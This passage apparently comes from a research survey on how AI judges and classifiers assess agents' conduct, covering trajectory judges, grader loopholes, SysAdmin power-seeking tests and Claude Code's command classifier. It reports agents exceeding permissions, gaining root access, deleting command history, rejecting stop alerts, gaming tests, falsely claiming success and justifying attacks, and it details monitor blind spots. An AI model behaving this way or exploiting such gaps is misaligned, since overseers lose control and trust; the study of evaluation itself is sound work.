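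Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility before it refunds anything. If the customer is eligible, it must refund exactly the authorised amount, and if not, it must escalate the case. Its reply must not promise anything the record doesn't support.

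A script that always follows the procedure produced the clean runs. A program then changed one thing in a clean run and replayed it, so each faulty run had a matching clean run. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other received every step, with instructions to check each one.

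The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, which sounds moderately useful. It even flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. But in those cases it was reading exactly the same text as in the clean twin, so it can't have detected anything. It was simply suspicious of certain replies, and it flagged 33% of the clean runs too. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

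paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

A judge that flags 7 of 10 faulty runs and 7 of their 10 clean counterparts has 70% recall but zero paired discrimination.

| Fault | Right refund or escalation? | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | No | 0 | 1.00 |
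| Looked up the policy for a made-up product | Always | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | Only for full-price refunds | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | Never | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stopped before acting | Never | Yes | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Always | Yes | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The last two columns give paired discrimination. Overall, the step-checking judge flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. With so few clean runs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, its precision could therefore be as low as 55%, while the reply-only judge's would be about 9%.

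The model needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When Mohammadi showed it every step but told it to report only problems with the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every unchecked or wrong refund, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had never read the policy.

Missing the invented promises was the surprising failure, because the evidence was visible in the run. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one invented sentence, an offer of a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. A judge that checks actions carefully may still accept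 the agent's closing message without checking it.

Real faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Mohammadi let the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 runs. An automatic check found faults in 13 of them, and in each the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13. In most of the runs it missed, the reply sounded as if the agent had settled the matter. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs where the check found no fault, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those.

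### Eleven ways for a coding agent to overstep

The support desk had one short procedure, but coding agents can go wrong in far more ways. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into 11 kinds. Its test set has about 7,400 tasks drawn from 115 real code repositories.

- **Code:** invalid syntax, changes to surrounding code, changes to how other code calls a function, and unwanted changes to existing functions or their documentation.
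- **Files:** creating, updating or deleting files without being asked, and reading too few or too many files.
- **System:** needless changes to the environment, such as installing packages, and excessive use of resources, such as repeating a command that keeps failing.
- **Task:** failing to do what the user asked.

Programs detect seven of these by comparing the code and files before and after a run. A judge model reads the log to detect the other four: file reading, environment damage, resource exhaustion and failure to follow instructions.

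An agent can produce a good result and still behave badly. On tasks that involved running or testing a function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 0.5% of runs but left behind files that nobody had requested in 79%. Many of these files were probably test scripts, which are only a nuisance, but the count does not distinguish between kinds of unrequested file.

To check the judge models, three annotators labelled each of 200 runs, and the majority vote set the final label. The table shows how often each model agreed with that label, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

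| Judge | File reading | Environment damage | Resource exhaustion | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) | 72.0% (0.37) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 68.5% (−0.12) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) |

Going by the percentages, Do and colleagues conclude that judges agree strongly with people on the first three and struggle with instruction following. Kappa gives a different picture. It corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

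κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

where *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if judge and annotators had assigned their labels independently. When violations are rare, nearly every label is "no violation", and *Pₑ* is close to 1. Gemini's 92.5% on environment damage is no better than the roughly 92.6% expected by chance.

If both sets of figures cover the same 200 runs, people found environment damage in about one run, none of the three judges flagged that run, and Gemini flagged about 14 others. One violation is far too few to show whether a judge can detect environment damage. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to rarity, but rarity undermines the high percentages just as much. Gemini also supplied the study's headline rates of environment damage, which reach 53% for one agent, so its false flags mean those rates could be much too high.

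Only one judge did clearly well, and only on file reading. Gemini's instruction-following verdicts were better than chance by a fair margin, even though they look like its worst.

Instruction following is still harder to judge than file reading. For file reading, the judge receives a list of the files the agent needed and looks for each one in the log. For instruction following, it has to track every action and work out whether their combined effect satisfies every requirement, since an edit at step 10 may be undone at step 40. Do and colleagues found that the judge's disagreements with people were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs.

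A tidier record can help judges spot unnecessary steps. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, gave judges a running list of each tool call, its input and its result. Once the agent had answered, the judge picked out the entries needed to reach that answer and counted the rest as unnecessary. GPT-4.1's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps rose from 81% with the ordinary record to 94%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 56% to 70%. Gains on a second dataset were mostly much smaller. The method also counts an unnecessary folder deletion the same as a repeated lookup.

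### Side effects in web tasks

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six researchers who work on web agents review 1,302 runs of tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating company records. For each run, the reviewers recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause unintended side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. Judge models then answered the same questions.

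| Judge | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall | Loops: precision | Loops: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 91.7% | 80.4% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0% | 34.7% | 82.8% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.0% | 55.6% | 88.1% | 72.6% |

The published recall figures imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects, so flagging every run would give a precision of 6.5%. GPT-4o flagged more than three-quarters of the runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged only about 180, including 25 of the 72 that had side effects. Loops were easier to flag correctly partly because more than half of the runs contained one.

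Rarity is only part of the explanation. An action that repeats five times is visible in the log, but deciding whether an action was "unnecessary" and "could" do harm takes knowledge of the website and of what the user would mind. The experts also had a screenshot of every step, while these judges had only the agent's actions and reasoning and a text version of the final page. The human labels may be unreliable too. Lù and colleagues report that a second annotator agreed 89% of the time on success, but they give no such figure for side effects.

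The judges also tended to accept the agent's claims. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter the user wanted, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Those judges are now old, but a later test also found frequent mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges misclassified 9% to 24% of agents' runs on phones. It warns that agents trained against lenient judges may appear to succeed while violating the constraints of their tasks.

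### Automatic checks have the same gap

It would be convenient to use ordinary programs to check for side effects, since an agent's written claims can't sway them. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the programs that grade agents on two popular sets of tasks. A correct run has to make the requested change and leave everything else as it was. Abrich edited correct runs, either spoiling the requested work or adding a change that nobody had requested.

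The graders rejected every run in which the edit had left the work missing or wrong, but they often passed runs with extra changes. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. A run that sent one of the requests twice also passed, because the grader matched requests to people and did not check how many there were. A similar duplicate passed in a music task. Across the variants of both tasks, the grader wrongly passed six runs. WorkArena's grader, when called once after the agent had submitted a form, passed all 36 runs that had filled in an additional field.

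Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results show that loopholes exist but not how often agents make mistakes that the graders miss. Agents do make this kind of mistake, though. In AppWorld's own baseline results, 29 failed runs sent the same payment request twice. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, and all three would give full reward to a run with the duplicate.

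One extra check per task, on the number of new records, was enough to close the AppWorld loopholes. It rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. But someone had to think of counting the records, and a judge agent that inspects the live system could help with that.

### What happened and what it meant

Judges might be good at recording what an agent did but poor at interpreting it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) seems at first to be a good test of this, because its judge had to do both.

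Choudhury and colleagues put two agents in a shared code repository. Each could edit only its own files, and changes to anyone else's had to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer stopped responding, the agents often made the changes for each other, although nobody had told them to and they had nothing to gain. The researchers call this a favour. In one case, a service needed permission to read secrets. The agent that owned the access file gave the permission to a role that two other services shared, so they received it too. Creating a new role for the one service would have worked.

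At least one favour occurred in 59% of the runs on the synthetic repositories. Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break another team's service even though a safe alternative existed. In these tasks, 44% of favours did damage.

A judge model, GPT-6 Sol, labelled whether the owner had made the change, endorsed it, refused or done nothing. If there was a favour, it also labelled whether the other agent had asked for it directly or the owner had volunteered. Two of the researchers labelled 50 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's answers. The judge matched their labels 98% of the time on what the owner had done and 92% on the type of favour.

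The six-point gap fits the idea but is far too small to support it. The 98% is one mistake in 50. The type of favour applied only to tasks with a favour, probably about half of the 50, so the 92% is about two mistakes. The type of favour is also more a matter of fact than interpretation, because the message log shows who had asked whom before the edit. The judge was also helped by receiving only the relevant messages and edits and having to support its labels with exact quotations.

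Choudhury and colleagues checked whether a favour had done harm by undoing the change and rerunning the other team's tests. If the failing tests then passed, the favour had caused the damage. They didn't ask the judge this question, which needed the most interpretation.

Mohammadi's results are better evidence for the distinction. The step-checking judge detected 257 faulty runs but misclassified the fault in 74 of them (29%). Some of these cases were debatable, since looking up a made-up product can reasonably count as using the wrong tool. But in the cases of invented promises, the judge missed something that had plainly happened.

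A better distinction for these cases is whether judges had something definite to compare the run with, such as a written procedure, a list of files or the recipients of a message. Judges did well when they had this, and badly when they had to decide for themselves whether an action was unnecessary. Even a written rule doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, as the promises show. The hardest cases are probably those where nobody wrote down what the agent was allowed to do. These include many cases where an agent gains access or control, which the SysAdmin tests examine.

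### What a critique should contain

These cases suggest that a critique of an agent's conduct should state the step, the change it made, the rule or permission it went against, and whether anyone can undo the change. None of these studies gave human reviewers critiques in this form. Critiques of two steps in the log example might look like this.

| | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Deleted the neighbouring folder "old" | Scheduled a nightly clean-up that runs as administrator |
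| Rule or permission | The request covered only log files more than 30 days old | The engineer asked for one deletion and provided an ordinary account |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only from a backup | Yes, by removing the job, but files it has already deleted would need a backup |

The step lets the reader go straight to the evidence. Describing the change itself, instead of just repeating the agent's account of it, guards against errors like the one about the cereal, because the reader can look for an order and find none.

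Naming the rule matters most for side effects. An engineer can check "The request covered only log files" against the request, and may answer that the agent was allowed to change the folder, but has no way to check "This action was unnecessary." If the critic can't point to any rule or permission, it should say so, because the owner then has to decide whether the action was acceptable.

Some evidence suggests that this much detail helps agents. Choudhury and colleagues gave agents reports of the damage their earlier favours had done. A version that listed the failing tests and the files responsible cut the share of harmful favours on trap tasks from 44% to 26%. A fuller version also quoted the exact lines before and after the change and stated that restoring them fixed the test. It cut the share to 21%, though with 20 runs per version the difference between the two could be chance. Agents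 did favours about as often as before, or slightly more, but chose safer ways to do them.

Knowing whether a change can be undone helps a person decide how urgently to act, but the judges in these studies didn't have to report it. Often a change can be only partly undone. For example, one of the two payment requests the coworker received for the same dinner can be withdrawn, but the coworker has already seen the notification.

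## Judging whether an agent sought power in the SysAdmin tests

A trajectory can show that an agent logged in with a key nobody had offered it. Whether that was power-seeking depends on what the job needed and what its owner allowed, and people can disagree about both. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven AI models a simulated job running a server and used a judge model to look for power-seeking in 2,800 tasks. The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human annotators rejected 11 of those flags.

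### Why the act alone doesn't settle it

Looking up the wrong order is a mistake whatever the agent intended. Gaining access is harder to judge, because the same act can be required, careless or an attempt to gain control. For example, an agent might add a login key to a server's administrator account, known as root, for any of these reasons.

| Request | Key the agent adds | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
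| "Give our new administrator access with this key" | The new administrator's | Required |
| The same | The new administrator's, and every other key in the same folder | Careless |
| "Allow only key-based logins" | One the agent made for itself | Power-seeking |

The command could look almost identical in all three cases, so a judge has to know what the engineer asked for and whose key it was. The careless version may be the most dangerous, since it could give a dozen strangers access.

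Researchers have long argued that we should expect even agents with harmless goals to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, trace this argument to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's work from 2012 onwards. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids interruption. Capable agents with very different goals may therefore pursue the same intermediate ones, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that tidies logs and one that writes sales reports could both benefit from a permanent administrator account.

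The argument shows that power is useful, but not that a given agent will seek it. Alparslan and colleagues also cite two philosophical objections from 2025. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that the timing and dominance of these drives may be more limited than in the usual accounts. Gallow argues that agents with different goals may also choose different intermediate strategies.

If the argument is even partly right, a reviewer can't infer much about an agent's goals from its attempt to gain access, because the agent may have been trying only to finish its task.

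### The simulated job

Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task needs. Their agents worked on a Linux server inside an isolated container. At each turn, the agent wrote a command, briefly described its thoughts and indicated whether it had finished.

Each run had ten tasks in a fixed order, all in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The agent could see the names of all ten tasks from the start, and it got feedback on its performance from automatic tests. Many of the tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line skill. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could finish without extra power but where extra power might seem useful. For example, an agent asked to create a user who can only read log files might also give itself passwordless root access.

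Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions. In one, the instructions warned that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In another, they said that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A third included both messages, and the baseline included neither. None of the instructions told the agent to seek power.

### What the judge looked for

Azarm and colleagues divided power-seeking into five categories.

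| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Adding its own key to the root account so that it can return |
| Increased autonomy | Giving itself root access without a password |
| Resource acquisition | Diverting computing power from other processes |
| Changes to the environment | Disabling security monitoring and calling it "optimization" |
| Concealment | Deleting the history of its commands |

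Each category had its own specialised judge, but the main results come from a single combined judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which assessed all five categories at once. This judge had to assign each behaviour to only one category, even if it could fit more than one. For example, a hidden way back into the server could count as both self-preservation and concealment.

The judge received the original instructions, every command with the agent's thoughts, and any message the researchers sent during the run, so it could distinguish an agent that installed monitoring tools on request from one that installed them unprompted. Unlike the judges in Counsel, it could also see what the agent did next. But Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that a judge faces the same uncertainty as the agent about what a task requires.

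Early versions of the judges flagged ordinary excess as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues rewrote the prompts, in part so that the judges would ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. This probably made the flags more useful, but the low rates below therefore depend on how the researchers defined power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues suggest that future work could include such cases to give an upper bound on the rate.

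The rule of one category per behaviour also affects the scores. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to restore a server's connection to a website, and the test checked for text that the live page no longer contained. GPT-5.2 ran its own web server with the expected page and redirected the site's address to it. The judge classed this as specification gaming (passing a test without doing what the test was meant to measure) and gave it a score of zero for changes to the environment. An engineer would want to know about the redirected address whichever category the judge chose.

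### What the judge flagged

The published rates imply the following counts, which add up to the 51 flags.

| Model | Tasks flagged, out of 400 | Rate before correction | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 6.0% | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 2.0% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.5% | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.8% | 0.28% |
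| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate of flagged tasks. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks in the baseline, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. With counts this small, the drop to 7 could be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro received nearly half of the flags. It often finished its task and then started on the next one in the queue, guessing from the name what the task involved. In one case it repaired some scripts as asked, then analysed log files and wrote a report that nobody had requested. The judge wrote in its critique that Gemini had invented a new task, and gave it the maximum score for changes to the environment. A person could accept every fact in that critique and still reject the verdict that Gemini sought power. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's flagged behaviour to hallucination or lack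 of skill, not strategy.

The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a sign of difficulty and conclude that some models misbehave more on harder tasks. But an agent that does extra work also uses extra turns, and a longer record gives the judge more to flag, so difficulty may explain only part of the gap.

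The headline rates leave out the agents' most frequent form of resistance. During some tasks, the researchers sent the agent a security alert telling it to abandon its work. The alert included a code mentioned in the agent's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as resistance to goal modification. Since their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight, a stricter reader might have counted it as power-seeking.

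The refusals also show how hard it is to judge motive. Claude argued that the alert came as a user message, not a system message, so someone who had stolen the code might have sent it. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. The alert was genuine and Claude was wrong to reject it, but an agent that obeys anyone with the right code is easy to hijack. GPT-5.2 went further and asked for a message signed under a scheme that didn't exist.

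### Correcting the rate with human labels

Two graduate researchers in AI safety reviewed all 51 flagged tasks and upheld 40 of the flags, a precision of 78%. They also reviewed 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed and found no power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues then used these labels to correct the overall rate.

The correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the judge leaves alone. If *θ* is the true rate of power-seeking, the judge's flags come from two groups:

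share flagged = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which Azarm and colleagues followed, credits this adjustment to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 30% of runs for power-seeking. The estimated true rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%, so more than half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

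The correction doesn't reveal which flags were false. Out of 1,000 runs, about 143 would involve power-seeking, and the judge would flag 129 of them. It would also flag 171 of the 857 harmless runs. An engineer looking at one of the 300 flagged runs knows it has a 43% chance of being a real case, but would have to read the run to find out whether it is. The correction also doesn't identify the 14 cases the judge missed. The formula is useful for comparing models or tracking a rate over time, but it is of little help in deciding what to do about a particular agent's nightly job.

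### Where the correction is weakest

In SysAdmin, the judge had a specificity of 99.6% and a sensitivity of 100%, measured against the annotators' labels. Azarm and colleagues calculated the sensitivity by assuming that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless, because they had found no missed cases in their sample.

Finding nothing in 51 random tasks is weak evidence when the behaviour is rare. With 95% confidence, it rules out only miss rates above about 5.7%, or 157 of the unflagged tasks, which is almost four times the 40 confirmed cases. The annotators later checked more unflagged tasks and again found nothing, but the paper doesn't report how many. If they had checked 300 in total, the limit would fall to about 27 missed cases. The true rate is therefore probably low, but 1.4% (40 of 2,800) is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

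As a check, Azarm and colleagues also explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant power-seeking by an agent that is following orders, though not necessarily subtler power-seeking. However, each run had ten tasks and the average overall score was only 0.093, so the judge may have flagged about one task per run.

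The correction treats the judge as equally reliable for every model and lowers each rate by roughly half a percentage point, which could distort the comparison between models. If all 11 rejected flags had been Gemini 2.5 Pro's, its true rate would have been 3.25% instead of 5.56%, and Claude Opus 4.6's would have stayed at 1.5%. An uneven split is plausible given what the researchers say about Gemini's hallucinations. People had reviewed every flag, so Azarm and colleagues could have avoided this problem by counting the upheld flags for each model.

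In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, the judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and a correction based on shared labels could give high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

When the behaviour is rare, the corrected rate is also very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If a judge with 90% sensitivity flags 2.5% of runs, the estimated true rate is 1.7% at a specificity of 99% and 0.6% at 98%. The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its false-positive rate. The result for Grok 4 Fast, which had no flags, would be slightly negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets negative rates to zero.

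### Judging one answer instead of a run

Many tests of power-seeking don't involve any actions. Alparslan and colleagues gave 76 written scenarios from a test called InstrumentalEval to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, at 16 points in its training. The scenarios covered behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 and wrote a one-sentence explanation. A score of 0.5 or more counted as power-seeking in the broad sense.

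The rate was 25% after the model had trained on example answers and 38% after it had trained on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46% early in the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12% by the end. These figures are far higher than SysAdmin's but measure something else. In one scenario, the model is in charge of a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and is asked for its plans, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes covert steps may only be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues accept that a high score shows that the reasoning appeared in the answer but doesn't establish that the model has such a goal.

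Scoring a single answer is quicker than reading a run, and every model faces the same situation. But a single answer doesn't show whether the model would carry out its plan, and scoring it can't detect power that an agent gains over several harmless-looking steps, as in the log example.

The judge's task is still not easy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers and agreed with GPT-4o 69% of the time on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate agreement. The detailed figures look worse. At the final point in training, GPT-4o flagged 9 of the 76 answers, so a second judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with it on 88.16%. Gemini's reported agreement is exactly that figure, and it matches what a judge that flagged nothing would get at 10 of the 16 points. The average gap between the two judges' scores at the final point, 0.224, also equals GPT-4o's average score, so Gemini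 apparently scored almost every answer at or near zero.

Either Gemini had a far stricter idea of what counts as seeking power, or something went wrong in the scoring. No humans labeled the answers, so we can't tell from the study which judge was more accurate. The fall from 25% to 12% therefore reflects only GPT-4o's verdicts.

### Visible reasoning as evidence of motive

In SysAdmin, the agent's stated thoughts sometimes decided the verdict. With its pass rate just below the 70% threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, "Let me try to fix some previously failed tasks". Most owners would welcome such repairs, and the judge's rules didn't count them as changes to the environment. But the judge scored this as self-preservation because Claude had said it wanted to get above the threshold. In one task, Claude mentioned the idea without acting on it and still received half the maximum score.

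If Claude had made the same repairs without giving a reason, the judge would have had little basis for a flag. A judge that relies on stated motives can therefore penalise an agent for being open. Azarm and colleagues stress that Claude never concealed its actions and always finished its assigned task first.

Stated reasoning is still worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that it gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but warns that this chance may be fragile. Reasoning can also mislead without any plan to deceive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined a real security incident, found that Anthropic's model often justified attacking real people by arguing, invalidly, that they were simulated. Stated reasoning may also become a weaker guide, since the UK AI Security Institute's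 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A critique of possible power-seeking should therefore separate the access an agent gained from its motive. It can first state what the access was and which permission it went against, as for any side effect, and then say what the agent's reasoning suggests and what else might explain the behaviour. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, asks researchers to write down two to five alternative explanations, such as confusion, role-play or following instructions, and to test them. In the log example, the agent may have created the nightly job because it wanted lasting access, or because it thought a regular clean-up would be helpful. The engineer should remove the job either way, but would have more reason to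 examine the agent's other runs if it wanted lasting access.

### Whether critiques help people judge power-seeking

There seems to be no published experiment on whether AI-written critiques help people judge if an agent sought power in these tests. SysAdmin's annotators checked the judge's verdicts, but Azarm and colleagues didn't compare people who had critiques with people who didn't. They also don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, so it isn't clear how consistently people can make these judgements.

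An experiment could use pairs of runs in which the agent does the same thing with and without permission, much like Mohammadi's matched faulty and clean runs. Only some people would see critiques, and the experiment would measure how well each group told the two versions apart. Counting flags would not be enough, because a confident claim of bad motive in a critique could make people suspicious of both versions. People had trouble with the single AI adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which is some reason to worry about this.

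## People and a classifier review dangerous commands in Claude Code

The SysAdmin judge assessed tasks after the agent had finished them, whereas Claude Code's actions are reviewed before they run. In August 2026, Anthropic moved most of that review from users to a classifier. To support the change, it published a trial in which 1,053 people and the classifier reviewed the same dangerous commands. The classifier did far better, but the people worked without its help, so the trial is weak evidence on whether an AI reviewer can improve human judgement.

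### How a classifier replaced most permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, more than the 93% reported in March.

Anthropic blames approval fatigue, its term for the inattention that sets in after many requests. Users' settings suggest more strongly than the approval rate does that many no longer wanted to review commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without a classifier, many of these users would probably have run commands with no review.

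Anthropic released the replacement, auto mode, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and to all users on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

### What the classifier receives and what it blocks

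Anthropic described the process in March:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the grounds that people can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. It first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking.
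4. If that answer is to block, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict.

The second pass removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the first pass alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

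The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

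The classifier therefore can't check some facts. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic now supplies some facts directly. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives a list of what has changed in the repository.

The default rules block, among other things, scanning for usable credentials, setting up scheduled jobs that give lasting access, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. In the log example, these rules would cover the search for another way in and the nightly job. The deletion of the folder named "old" would be harder to judge, because the classifier would receive the folder's name but not a list of its contents.

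A user's request can lift most of these blocks if it is specific enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the branch's history, while "clean up the repo" does not. Some rules, such as the one against sending data outside the organisation, apply regardless of what the user asks for.

In the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" had not mentioned force-pushing. The user is best placed to correct this kind of mistake, but Claude Code runs allowed actions without asking them.

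When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Users get a short notice naming the rule, and can open a list of recent denials and let the agent retry one. The agent therefore sees the classifier's explanation before the user does, and both see explanations only for blocked actions.

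Users can set rules that require Claude Code to ask them before it runs particular commands, such as those that push code. Claude Code applies these rules before it calls the classifier, so users have no AI verdict to consult when deciding.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour mattered. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

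The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers approved and allowed 6 they refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
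| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had run a command only when both the person and the classifier approved it, 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands would have been stopped, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human check would have raised the share by about 0.6 percentage points, but it would also have brought back every prompt.

People also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize as dangerous. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but these testers missed most of the commands that the classifier missed.

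Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though it could also be partly because testers who click through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the gap between people and the classifier, because testers approved roughly five in six dangerous commands even early on. Many may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared.

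### Replacement is not assistance

Testers had less reason to care than a developer would, because the command appeared to threaten a test environment set up for the study, and they could reasonably have decided that nothing valuable was at stake. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so real users might refuse more or fewer dangerous commands than these testers did.

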